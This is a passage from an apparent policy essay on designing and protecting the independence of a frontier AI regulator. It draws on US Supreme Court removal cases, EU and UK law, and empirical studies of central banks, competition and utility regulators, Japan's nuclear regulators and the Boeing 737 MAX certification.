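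A merits appeal gives a company more protection against a biased or mistaken regulator. But it moves the final decision to judges, who may know less about frontier models than the regulator, and favours the side with more money for experts. A full appeal could also outlast a model's most profitable months. A sensible division would allow merits appeals against fines and licence withdrawals, where delay does little harm. Orders that delay or suspend a model would instead go to a fast judicial review, decided within perhaps two weeks. These orders should normally stay in force during the review, because a court cannot undo a dangerous release.

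Appeals also tend to push a regulator toward leniency. A developer will challenge a decision to block its model, but nobody has the same incentive to challenge a decision to clear one. If the regulator wrongly blocked five models and wrongly cleared five, the courts might hear only about the blocked ones, and its staff would learn that they are less likely to be challenged if they clear a model. Parliament could correct this by funding a public advocate with access to the test results and a right to seek review of clearances.

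### When the evidence is secret

Much of what a frontier AI regulator knows will be commercially secret, classified or both. Companies will not want rivals to learn how their models work, and a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could serve as instructions for misusing it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

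The proposal is to set three levels of disclosure before there are any classified findings, because national security restrictions tend to expand when nobody has defined them. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would see confidential findings about its own model, and only people with security clearance would see the details of classified capabilities. A small group with clearance could use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

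A minister who can classify any of the regulator's findings can hide an embarrassing one, such as a finding that a model the armed forces already use failed its tests. The regulator should therefore always be free to publish a basic rating and the date of its decision. If ministers object to publishing more, a judge with security clearance could quickly decide whether publication would cause real harm.

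Courts can handle commercial secrets more easily than classified evidence. Judges in competition cases often let a company's outside lawyers and experts see a rival's confidential documents if they agree not to show them to their client. An expert who may soon work for another developer should not qualify, which will rule out many of the best ones. A security-cleared lawyer can challenge classified evidence on a company's behalf, but usually cannot take the company's instructions after reading it. The company may have a simple explanation for a suspicious test result and never learn that it needed to give one. The regulator can reduce this unfairness by giving the company a summary with enough detail to answer, such as the type of attack and the model version it tested.

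The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine classified material, but the Prime Minister can require it to remove passages from its reports. A security-cleared committee overseeing an AI regulator should at least have the right to tell Parliament that it disagrees with a decision, even when it cannot say why.

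## What constitutions forbid and require

A legislature can protect a regulator from ministers only as far as the constitution allows. The US Supreme Court now reads the Constitution as forbidding Congress from limiting the president's power to remove the leaders of almost any federal agency that regulates companies. In some fields, EU law requires more independence than national governments want to give. The UK Parliament can grant a regulator any degree of independence and can withdraw it at any time.

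### Humphrey's Executor and Trump v. Slaughter

For 91 years, independent agencies in the United States relied on a case about the firing of William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). President Franklin Roosevelt asked Humphrey to resign and, when he refused, fired him in a one-line letter, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay.

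In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the President must control the people who execute the laws. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it ruled unanimously that Congress could bar the President from removing a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The Court said the FTC was different because its work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", such as judging charges of unfair competition and reporting to Congress. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

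In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order, took the case early and, on 29 June 2026, ruled against her six to three.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the Supreme Court majority that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the President alone, and that the officers who help use it are the President's assistants. Because the President answers to voters for what these officers do, he argued, the President must be able to dismiss them for any reason. The Constitution has no clause on dismissing such officers, so Roberts relied on its structure and on early practice. In 1789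 the first Congress rewrote a bill on the foreign affairs secretary so that it assumed the President already had the power to remove officers, rather than granting that power.

The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, except that the leaders of an agency with no executive power may still be protected from dismissal by the President. This exception will rarely help a regulator, because Roberts counted three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing them in federal court. A frontier AI regulator that set risk thresholds, suspended models and sought fines would have all three. The President could therefore dismiss its entire board over a decision about one model.

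Roberts argued that this makes government more accountable, because people know whom to blame when officials use power badly. He added that agencies insulated from the President often become more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and that the Constitution leaves Congress and the President to balance them against accountability. She pointed out that presidents could already influence the FTC in other ways, such as by choosing its chair and shaping its budget. She argued that other safeguards also fail without removal protection, because a president can defeat a rule on party balance by firing the other party's members. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had two of its five commissioners left.

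The suspension of Fable 5 that same month suggests that Roberts's argument is incomplete. Voters knew which administration had acted, but they did not learn from the private letter what evidence the administration had or who had weighed it. A president's power to fire officials makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but voters also need to know the reasons to judge it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned about how much power the President would gain. Congress had given independent agencies broad authority to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. A company out of favour with the White House might now survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. An AI developer would face the same risk, since an AI regulator would be only one of several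 agencies with power over it.

The ruling decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar provisions at dozens of agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". Sotomayor's list of affected bodies includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from which Trump had already removed Christopher Hanson without stating a cause.

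### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four. They serve 14-year terms and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) left her in office while she challenged the dismissal, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. A social media post demanding that she resign was not enough. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true.

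The majority also upheld the removal protection, relying mainly on history. In 1791 the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit. A second bank followed in 1816, and the President appointed only five of its 25 directors. The Court concluded that the founding generation had deliberately kept monetary policy away from the President, and that the Federal Reserve continued this tradition.

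Part of that reasoning would apply to a frontier AI regulator. If people suspect a regulator cleared a model to please the President, that regulator's approvals lose much of their value, even if the suspicion is wrong. The Court also said the central bank need not stay "trapped in amber", and Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy.

The historical part would be much harder to satisfy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents for other bodies, and there is no obvious eighteenth-century precedent for an independent licensing authority for dangerous technology. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have let Trump remove Cook, objected that the early banks had no sovereign power. If those banks are a strained precedent for the Federal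 Reserve, they are a much weaker one for a body that could order a company to withdraw its product.

Congress probably could not solve the problem by giving AI safety regulation to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that it is still an open question how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while protected.

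### White House supervision of agency rules

Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, had already brought independent agencies under closer White House supervision. These agencies must send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which has reviewed other agencies' rules for decades. The White House budget office can set performance standards for them and adjust how they spend their money during the year. The order also binds agency staff to the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks.

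An AI regulator would therefore have to show the White House a draft risk threshold before publishing it. The review covers rules, not individual cases, but the other provisions could affect a single developer. The budget office might hold back money for a particular testing programme, or the Attorney General might interpret "covered model" to exclude one company's product. Before *Slaughter*, commissioners who resisted such pressure could at least argue that the President had no lawful ground to fire them.

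### What Congress can still do

Congress can still give commissioners fixed terms, but the Supreme Court explained in *Cook* that, without removal protection, a term sets only the maximum time an officer can serve. Fixed terms do bring each post back before the Senate regularly. Commissioners are also harder to replace than a single director, because the law on temporary appointments lets presidents install acting heads at many agencies but excludes seats on independent commissions. A president who fired AI commissioners would normally need the Senate's agreement to replace them.

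The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could add quorum and supermajority rules. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the President's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. If the President fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three cannot act. If developers need approval before releasing a model, this blocks every release, so the President has reason to fill the seats quickly. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, the two dismissals leave the commission unable to block any release.

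The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. But it might see a veto for the opposing party's commissioners as an attempt to restore independence indirectly. A president might also refuse to appoint members of the opposing party. The Bulwark describes a bill on cryptocurrency markets as a test of whether Congress will stop presidents from turning commissions into one-party bodies.

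#### Published directions and required findings

Congress could require the White House to publish any direction it gives the regulator. The Clean Air Act similarly requires the Environmental Protection Agency to publish the drafts of certain rules that it sends for White House review, along with other agencies' written comments. Presidents would probably object that a broader duty would violate the confidentiality of their discussions with advisers.

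Congress has a stronger case for requiring disclosure when a direction concerns a single company. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court accepted an undisclosed meeting with the President about a general rule, but said that due process might require disclosure if such talks concerned the outcome of a particular case. In 1993 another appeals court held that the ban on private contacts with officials deciding a formal case applied to the President and White House staff. But the court treated them as outsiders to the agency, a view that is harder to maintain after *Slaughter*.

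The Act could constrain even a regulator that wanted to please the President by allowing a suspension only if the regulator found, on written evidence, that a model created a specified danger. A president could fire officials until one agreed to sign the order, but a court could still cancel it for lack of evidence. Congress should give the power to suspend models to the agency rather than the President, because courts do not review the President's own acts under the ordinary law on administrative procedure. Congress should also expressly provide for judicial review, since the export control statute cited in the Fable 5 letter excludes review under that law. The main legal doubt is how closely judges would examine findings based on national security.

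Other Supreme Court rulings also give Congress reason to be specific. Just Security lists cases in which the Court rejected sweeping uses of agency power, including a national eviction ban and a vaccine-or-test rule during the COVID-19 pandemic. A vague power to take "necessary safety measures" might therefore not support an order to withdraw a leading AI model. An AI regulator might also have to seek some penalties in court, because *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave people accused of securities fraud a right to a jury when the government seeks fines.

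#### Courts and private lawsuits

Congress could require a judge's approval before the regulator suspends a model. Federal judges have life tenure, so the President cannot threaten their jobs. But the Constitution limits them to judicial work. A judge could decide whether evidence proved an imminent danger of mass death, much as judges decide whether to grant injunctions, but probably could not decide how much risk the country should accept. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review a radio licensing decision because the lower court had been acting as a second radio regulator.

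A judge can stop an order against a developer the President dislikes, but cannot easily make the regulator act against one the President favours. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court repeated that the choice to seek a court order lies at the core of executive power.

*Congress Must Stand Up to the Supreme Court’s Attacks on Independent Agencies* (2025) proposes giving members of the public more rights to sue when agencies fail to enforce the law. Its model is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which lets workers sue for discrimination after a federal agency has reviewed their claim. In AI cases, people would struggle to prove a personal injury, since federal courts usually reject lawsuits about a risk that everyone shares. They could more easily win compensation after an attack that an AI model made possible than stop the model's release.

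#### An independent tester

*Slaughter* leaves more room for a body that only investigates and reports. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could therefore set up a team of model testers in the legislative branch, alongside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The President cannot fire the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. The testers could publish a finding that a model was dangerous, and the President's appointees would have to decide openly how to respond.

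The testers would have trouble getting access to models, because forcing developers to open them under threat of a fine would probably count as executing the law. The testers would need the developers' consent, a subpoena from Congress, or an executive agency willing to demand access for them. Congress could also require the regulator itself to report to it, but presidents of both parties have claimed a right to review such reports before Congress sees them.

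*Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can protect judges on specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from removal. It also left this question open for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior presidential appointee. Congress might therefore be able to create an AI licensing tribunal with protected judges, or protect the regulator's chief scientist. But Sotomayor saw little in the majority's logic to justify treating these officials differently, and The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) discusses whether specialised tribunals can survive presidential control. Ordinary staff may also be at risk. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the majority had mentioned no exception for civil service protections.

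#### States and private bodies

The President cannot fire state officials, so a state could create its own AI regulator with whatever independence its constitution allows. A large state's rules could influence developers nationwide. But Congress can displace state law, and a developer could argue that a state interfered with interstate commerce by blocking its model. Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal licensing system. The Supreme Court ruled this way partly because the President would not control the people carrying out federal law.

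The Constitution limits the power that a private regulator can hold, even one supervised by a federal agency, like the body that oversees stockbrokers. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding terms for others, but in 1940 it allowed private boards to propose prices that a federal agency could approve or change. A private AI regulator is therefore more likely to be constitutional if a federal agency has the final say. But the President can dismiss that agency's leaders, so the agency control that helps make the private body lawful also reduces its independence. Appeals courts have disagreed about how much agency control is enough, for example in challenges to the private authority that regulates safety in American horse racing.

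Congress has the most influence over the regulator before creating it. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president can veto any attempt to take powers back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover what it gave away by a simple majority. An AI Act could avoid this by making the regulator's powers expire every four years, so that a president who had used them to punish a company would have to persuade Congress to renew them. An expiry date raises little constitutional doubt, but a deadlocked Congress might let the country's only controls on dangerous models lapse.

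### Independence as a requirement of EU law

In the EU, governments have gone to court to defend their control over regulators and lost. In the first major case, an EU directive required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence", but Germany's state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data. Germany argued that these authorities were independent of the companies, that the oversight only ensured they obeyed the law, and that democracy required them to answer to elected governments.

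In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), the Court of Justice held that German state governments' oversight of data protection authorities broke EU law, which required those authorities to be completely independent. This requirement ruled out indirect influence as well as orders. The mere risk of political influence was enough to breach it, because an authority might adjust its decisions to suit the government. The Court noted that a government might want companies' data for tax or police purposes, or want to protect a locally important business. It also rejected the argument that such independence was undemocratic, because parliament could still define the authorities' powers, appoint their leaders or have the government do so, and require reports, while courts could review their decisions.

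The second case, also called *Commission v Germany* (C-718/18, 2021), concerned general rules. German law let the federal government issue regulations on how to calculate energy network charges and on the terms of access, which the energy regulator then applied. The Court held that EU directives reserved these matters for the regulator, so the government could not decide them even through rules that treated every network company alike. It saw no conflict with democracy, because EU legislation already set the principles the regulator had to follow. Germany later gave the regulator the power to set the methods itself.

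Both rulings interpret particular directives, so they do not create a general right to independence for every regulator.

#### The AI Act and the AI Office

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one authority that supervises AI products on the market and one that oversees the bodies certifying them. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The article does not include the word "complete" and, unlike the energy directives, does not expressly ban government instructions, so it is unclear whether a member state could give these powers to a ministry. The Act sets a stricter standard for certain high-risk uses, including in policing and migration, where the supervising authorities must have the same safeguards as data protection authorities.

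The European Commission, not these national authorities, is the main supervisor of frontier models. Article 88 gives it exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and has no legal personality of its own. Because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, a prime minister could not lawfully order the Office to spare a domestic developer.

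The Office has no such protection from the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The AI Act forbids the scientific experts who advise the Office from taking instructions from anyone, but the Office's own staff still answer to the Commission. If the experts warned that a model was dangerous, the commissioners could lawfully leave it on the market, and the public might not learn how far the decision departed from the technical advice.

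#### The limits on a separate EU agency

Moving the work to a separate agency would raise a problem of delegation. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not a wide discretion that lets another body make policy. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to keep down the price of scrap metal.

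The Court later showed that agencies can still hold strong powers under this *Meroni* doctrine. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities agency's power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The UK had argued that the power was too broad. The Court disagreed because the legislation specified the threats that could justify a ban, required the agency to consult other bodies, and made the bans temporary.

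An EU agency for frontier AI could therefore test models, and could probably suspend one that met criteria set out in legislation. A power to decide how much catastrophic risk Europe should accept would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. A developer could even argue that choosing between a cautious and an optimistic risk estimate amounts to making policy. Changing the treaties could remove the doubt, as it did for the European Central Bank, but every member state would have to agree.

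National constitutions can also make it difficult to give a regulator independence from ministers. Sweden's bans ministers from deciding an authority's cases, but Article 20 of Austria's makes officials follow their superiors' instructions by default. An Austrian Act can free a body from instructions only for certain kinds of work, including economic supervision and tasks for which EU law requires independence. The Act must still give ministers appropriate oversight, including at least a right to information about the body's work. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria partly because its Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about the data protection authority's work.

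### What Parliament can give and take back

No UK law ranks above an Act of Parliament. Parliament could ban ministers from instructing an AI regulator, protect its board from dismissal and guarantee its budget for ten years, and the courts would enforce these protections against ministers. But a later Parliament could repeal them by a simple majority.

Parliament could try to make repeal harder by requiring a larger majority, but this might achieve little. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, the House of Commons could call an early election only if two-thirds of its members voted for one. In 2019 the government could not get that many votes, so Parliament set an election date by passing a short Act, which needed only a simple majority.

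A written constitution does not necessarily give regulators more protection. In *Ocean Port Hotel* (2001), a hotel in British Columbia challenged a two-day suspension of its liquor licence. It argued that the members of the board that had upheld the suspension were too dependent on the government because they served at its pleasure. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitution did not guarantee such a tribunal independence, so the legislature could choose how much to give it.

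Statutory independence protects a British regulator from ministers acting alone, but a government with a reliable majority can remove that protection by passing a new law. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year. The regulator keeps its powers in the meantime, and the government might lose interest in the dispute that prompted the bill.

The protection is much weaker if ministers can change the regulator without a new Act. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let them abolish or merge listed bodies by an order that Parliament had to approve but could not amend. An AI statute should say that only another Act can abolish the regulator, change its objectives or reduce its independence. That clause would bind ministers unless a later Parliament repealed it.

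A government can also abolish a regulator to remove an unwelcome head. Hungary replaced its data protection office with a new authority at the start of 2012 and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that this broke EU law, because the threat of losing office early could make a regulator obey the government. A British government with a majority could lawfully do the same to an AI regulator through an Act that created a successor with a new chair. An international agreement might require the UK to keep its regulator independent, but British courts would still apply an Act that clearly broke the agreement.

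## Evidence from other regulators

The case for statutory independence rests on the claims that legal protection makes a regulator independent in practice and that independent regulators make better decisions. Researchers have tested both claims mainly on central banks, competition authorities and utility regulators, whose results they can measure every year. Nuclear and aviation disasters are too rare to provide such a yearly measure, so the best evidence on safety regulators comes from inquiries into what went wrong.

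### Does the law change practice?

Hanretty and Koop tested whether legal protection works by comparing the statutes of their 87 West European regulators with the agencies' actual independence, which they measured from how often and when agency heads left office. Their regression grouped agencies by country and adjusted for differences such as the strength of the rule of law and the number of veto players.

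Regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. A rise of one standard deviation in formal independence (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. The strength of a country's rule of law mattered far more. For the Greek financial markets regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to match Norway's rule of law and give the regulator nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample.

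Even this modest result is fragile. Before any adjustment, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. Legal protections may still help, because governments may write the strongest ones where they are most tempted to interfere, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. But the finding depends on making the right adjustments. It also weakened when Hanretty and Koop counted new heads appointed within nine or twelve months of a change of government, rather than six.

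The study found no sign that regulators in politically prominent fields were less independent. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because the study measured the prominence of the ministry linked to each regulator, not of the regulator itself.

Central banks show a wider gap between law and practice. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They judged 50 of the changes politically motivated, based on press reports, and all but five of these were in emerging markets. Countries whose laws gave the central bank more independence had politically motivated changes about as often as the others. Bolhuis and colleagues also cite research finding that reforms to strengthen central bank independence tended to come with more political appointments. Ennser-Jedenastik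 found a similar pattern among regulators.

### Do independent competition authorities make better decisions?

Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, tested the second claim on competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They measured quality by the one-to-five-star ratings that the trade publication Global Competition Review gives each authority every year. The publication's editors base the ratings on a survey, answered mostly by lawyers and economists who deal with the authorities, and on their own interviews and data.

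An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of earning at least four stars. Moving it into the top fifth for formal independence raised that chance to just over 40%, a larger increase than adding 100 staff produced. The analysis adjusted for factors including staff numbers, legal powers and the general effectiveness of each country's government.

Individual authorities often depart from this pattern, as five examples from the sample show. An independence score of zero is roughly average.

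| Authority | Independence score | First and last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2013–14 | 2.17 | 3 and 3 |
| US Federal Trade Commission, 2004–14 | 1.52 | 4.5 and 5 |
| Turkey, 2011–14 | 1.48 | 2.5 and 3 |
| Germany, 2004–14 | −1.44 | 4 and 5 |
| Poland, 2007–14 | −3.52 | 2.5 and 3 |

Germany's Federal Cartel Office received top ratings despite weak statutory independence, perhaps because German ministers seldom interfere with it. The ratings are also opinions, from only about one in seven of the experts invited to the survey, and these experts may have rated an authority highly partly because it had a reputation for independence. Koop and Hanretty left out authorities that were part of a ministry, so their results cannot show whether moving a regulator out of a ministry improves its work.

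The researchers expected accountability to politicians to improve quality too, but it seemed to reduce it. Moving the average authority into the top fifth for accountability cut its chance of four stars from 20% to about 12%, though the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The duties they counted were mostly routine, such as sending annual plans, budgets and reports to the government and parliament. These take up staff time and may encourage an authority to anticipate what politicians want. The finding is a reason to limit such duties, but not a reason to avoid publishing the reasoning behind important decisions, which the study did not measure.

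### Central banks and inflation

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992), the best-known early study, covered up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It scored each bank's statute on 16 criteria, recorded how often governors changed, and used regressions to compare both with inflation. To stop a few countries with extreme inflation from dominating the results, it measured inflation as the share of its value that money lost each year, which is 50% when prices double.

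In industrial countries, a central bank statute that scored 0.3 higher for legal independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with money losing value about 1.8 percentage points more slowly each year. In developing countries, the statute made no measurable difference, but replacing the bank's governor every two years instead of every five was associated with an annual loss about 8.4 points higher. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had above-average statutes and some of the world's worst inflation. Japan had a weak statute and low inflation, which Cukierman and colleagues attributed partly to its finance ministry's strong dislike of inflation.

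Limits on lending to the government accounted for almost all of the statute's effect in industrial countries. Rules on appointing and dismissing the governor and on who had the final word in a dispute with ministers had no significant additional effect. A ban on a particular act may therefore constrain governments more than a general grant of independence. For an AI regulator, the equivalent might be a ban on releasing any model that has not completed its tests, which would bind ministers as well as the regulator. But the study covered only 21 industrial countries, and the provisions tended to occur together, so it could not reliably separate their effects.

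Cukierman and colleagues thought that inflation could also affect independence, because high inflation damaged a central bank's reputation and made it easier for the government to take control. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* add that a country may create an independent bank because it already wants stable prices, in which case that public attitude would explain both the bank's independence and the low inflation.

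Later studies try to address this by following countries through legal reforms. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) used data from 155 countries between 1972 and 2023 and found that reforms increasing independence made monetary policy more disciplined and credible, especially in democracies. A European Central Bank study, reported in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), measured credibility by how closely inflation matched its target and estimated that an average reform improved it by 6% after ten years. The bank has an obvious interest in the answer. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) still describe the evidence on inflation as conflicting.

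#### Measuring political pressure directly

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, measures interference itself, using US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. The schedules list more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. President Nixon had 160 of them, and the Clinton administration had six. Presidents may also call a central banker for advice in a crisis. To separate political pressure from ordinary contact, Drechsel used the period before the 1972 election, when Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for lower interest rates.

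Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon put on the Fed, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over the following decade without increasing output or employment. But his method assumes that political pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices, so the data determine only how large and lasting the price rise is. The main estimate also relies heavily on Nixon, though Drechsel got similar results when he added President Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

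Bolhuis and colleagues found that after politically motivated changes of governor, interest rates fell and inflation rose. Unlike in Drechsel's study, economic growth also rose for a time, which would help explain why governments interfere. The damage was worst when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to finance the government. In those cases, long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years. The main weakness is that Bolhuis and colleagues had to judge governments' motives from news reports, and journalists may look harder for political motives in countries whose economies are already in trouble.

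### Electricity, telephones and banks

Utility regulators face a version of the commitment problem. A company that has built a power station cannot move it, so the government may be tempted to force its prices down. John Cubbin and Jon Stern (2006) studied whether better regulation encouraged electricity investment in 28 developing countries between 1980 and 2001. They scored each country on whether it had a regulatory law, a regulator separate from the ministry, funding from licence fees, and freedom to pay staff outside civil service scales. In regressions that followed the same countries over time, higher scores were associated with more generating capacity per person, and the benefit kept growing for more than ten years as regulators gained experience and a reputation.

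Capacity is an imperfect measure of good decisions because a regulator can attract investment by letting companies overcharge. Many countries also created a regulator while they were selling state companies or borrowing from international lenders, and Cubbin and Stern could only partly adjust for these changes.

Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) examined a conflict of interest closer to the one in AI. They studied the prices that rival telephone companies paid to connect to the former monopoly's network in the 15 countries then in the EU. These prices tended to be higher where the state still owned a large share of the former monopoly, but a more independent regulator reduced the effect. This supports keeping decisions away from ministers who have a stake in one competitor, though the study covers only a small group of countries over a few years.

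The evidence on bank supervisors is mixed. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, compared reforms in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019 with data on individual banks. Reforms that made supervisors more independent were associated with fewer bad loans. Bad loans are an imperfect measure, because a strict supervisor may force banks to admit losses that a lenient one would let them hide. An earlier paper by Fraccaroli covered 116 countries and found no significant difference in bad loans between those where a central bank, a separate agency or both supervised the banks. The two results are compatible if a supervisor's freedom from political pressure matters more than which institution it belongs to. Jordana and Rosas, who studied banking regulators in 81 countries, found that the benefits of independence depended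 largely on the country's political system.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut power to its reactors' cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between regulating the industry and promoting it.

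The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty that Japan joined in the 1990s, already discouraged this arrangement. Article 8 requires "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It also requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. But it does not require a separate ministry, and countries enforce the treaty only by reviewing one another's reports. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy promotion branch, though it suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer.

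The IAEA's expert advisory group had set a more demanding standard in its 2003 report *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (INSAG-17). It argued that regulators need protection from undue pressure by industry as well as politicians, and that this protection depends as much on their expertise, secure funding and openly explained decisions as on their legal position.

After the accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own commission of inquiry, chaired by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions but did not specifically instruct it to take any. NISA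 also failed to pass on measures that the United States had introduced after the attacks of September 2001 to keep reactors cool in an emergency. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

These failures had more to do with industry than with orders from ministers. The commission concluded that the companies knew much more than their regulators and used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules. The Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body outside the ministry, did no better. In the early 1990s it decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power, then asked the companies to write the justification.

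The inquiry could not show what a more independent regulator would have done. A different company ran the Onagawa power station, which was closer to the earthquake's centre but survived, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. NISA regulated both plants, so that company's own caution made a large difference. But part of a regulator's job is to require such caution from companies that lack it.

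#### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). It is attached to the environment ministry, but under its Act the five commissioners exercise their powers independently. The Prime Minister appoints them for five-year terms with the Diet's consent, and people employed by nuclear companies cannot serve. Another rule barred staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions during the first five years. This was meant to stop officials from treating a post at the regulator as a short break from a career in those ministries.

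Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has used its powers against the industry. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban until December 2023. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time under its new rules, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor, at Tsuruga.

Politicians and the ministry have still influenced the NRA. In 2014 the government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whom the industry considered too strict, and gave a seat to a nuclear engineer who had received industry funding. In 2022 the NRA's staff held undisclosed talks with the industry ministry about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for a new system of checks on older reactors, and the dissenter objected that the change would not improve safety.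 Both episodes were lawful, and they involved appointments and informal contacts, which are the hardest to control by statute.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design. The main problem with the approval was the FAA's reliance on Boeing. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, but the department's political leaders do not appear to have ordered it to approve the aircraft.

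American law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to a manufacturer's employees, who work on the regulator's behalf while the company pays them. About 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. In 2019 a review by aviation authorities from several countries found that Boeing had not properly updated the documents it gave the FAA, and that the FAA had never assessed the system as a whole. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

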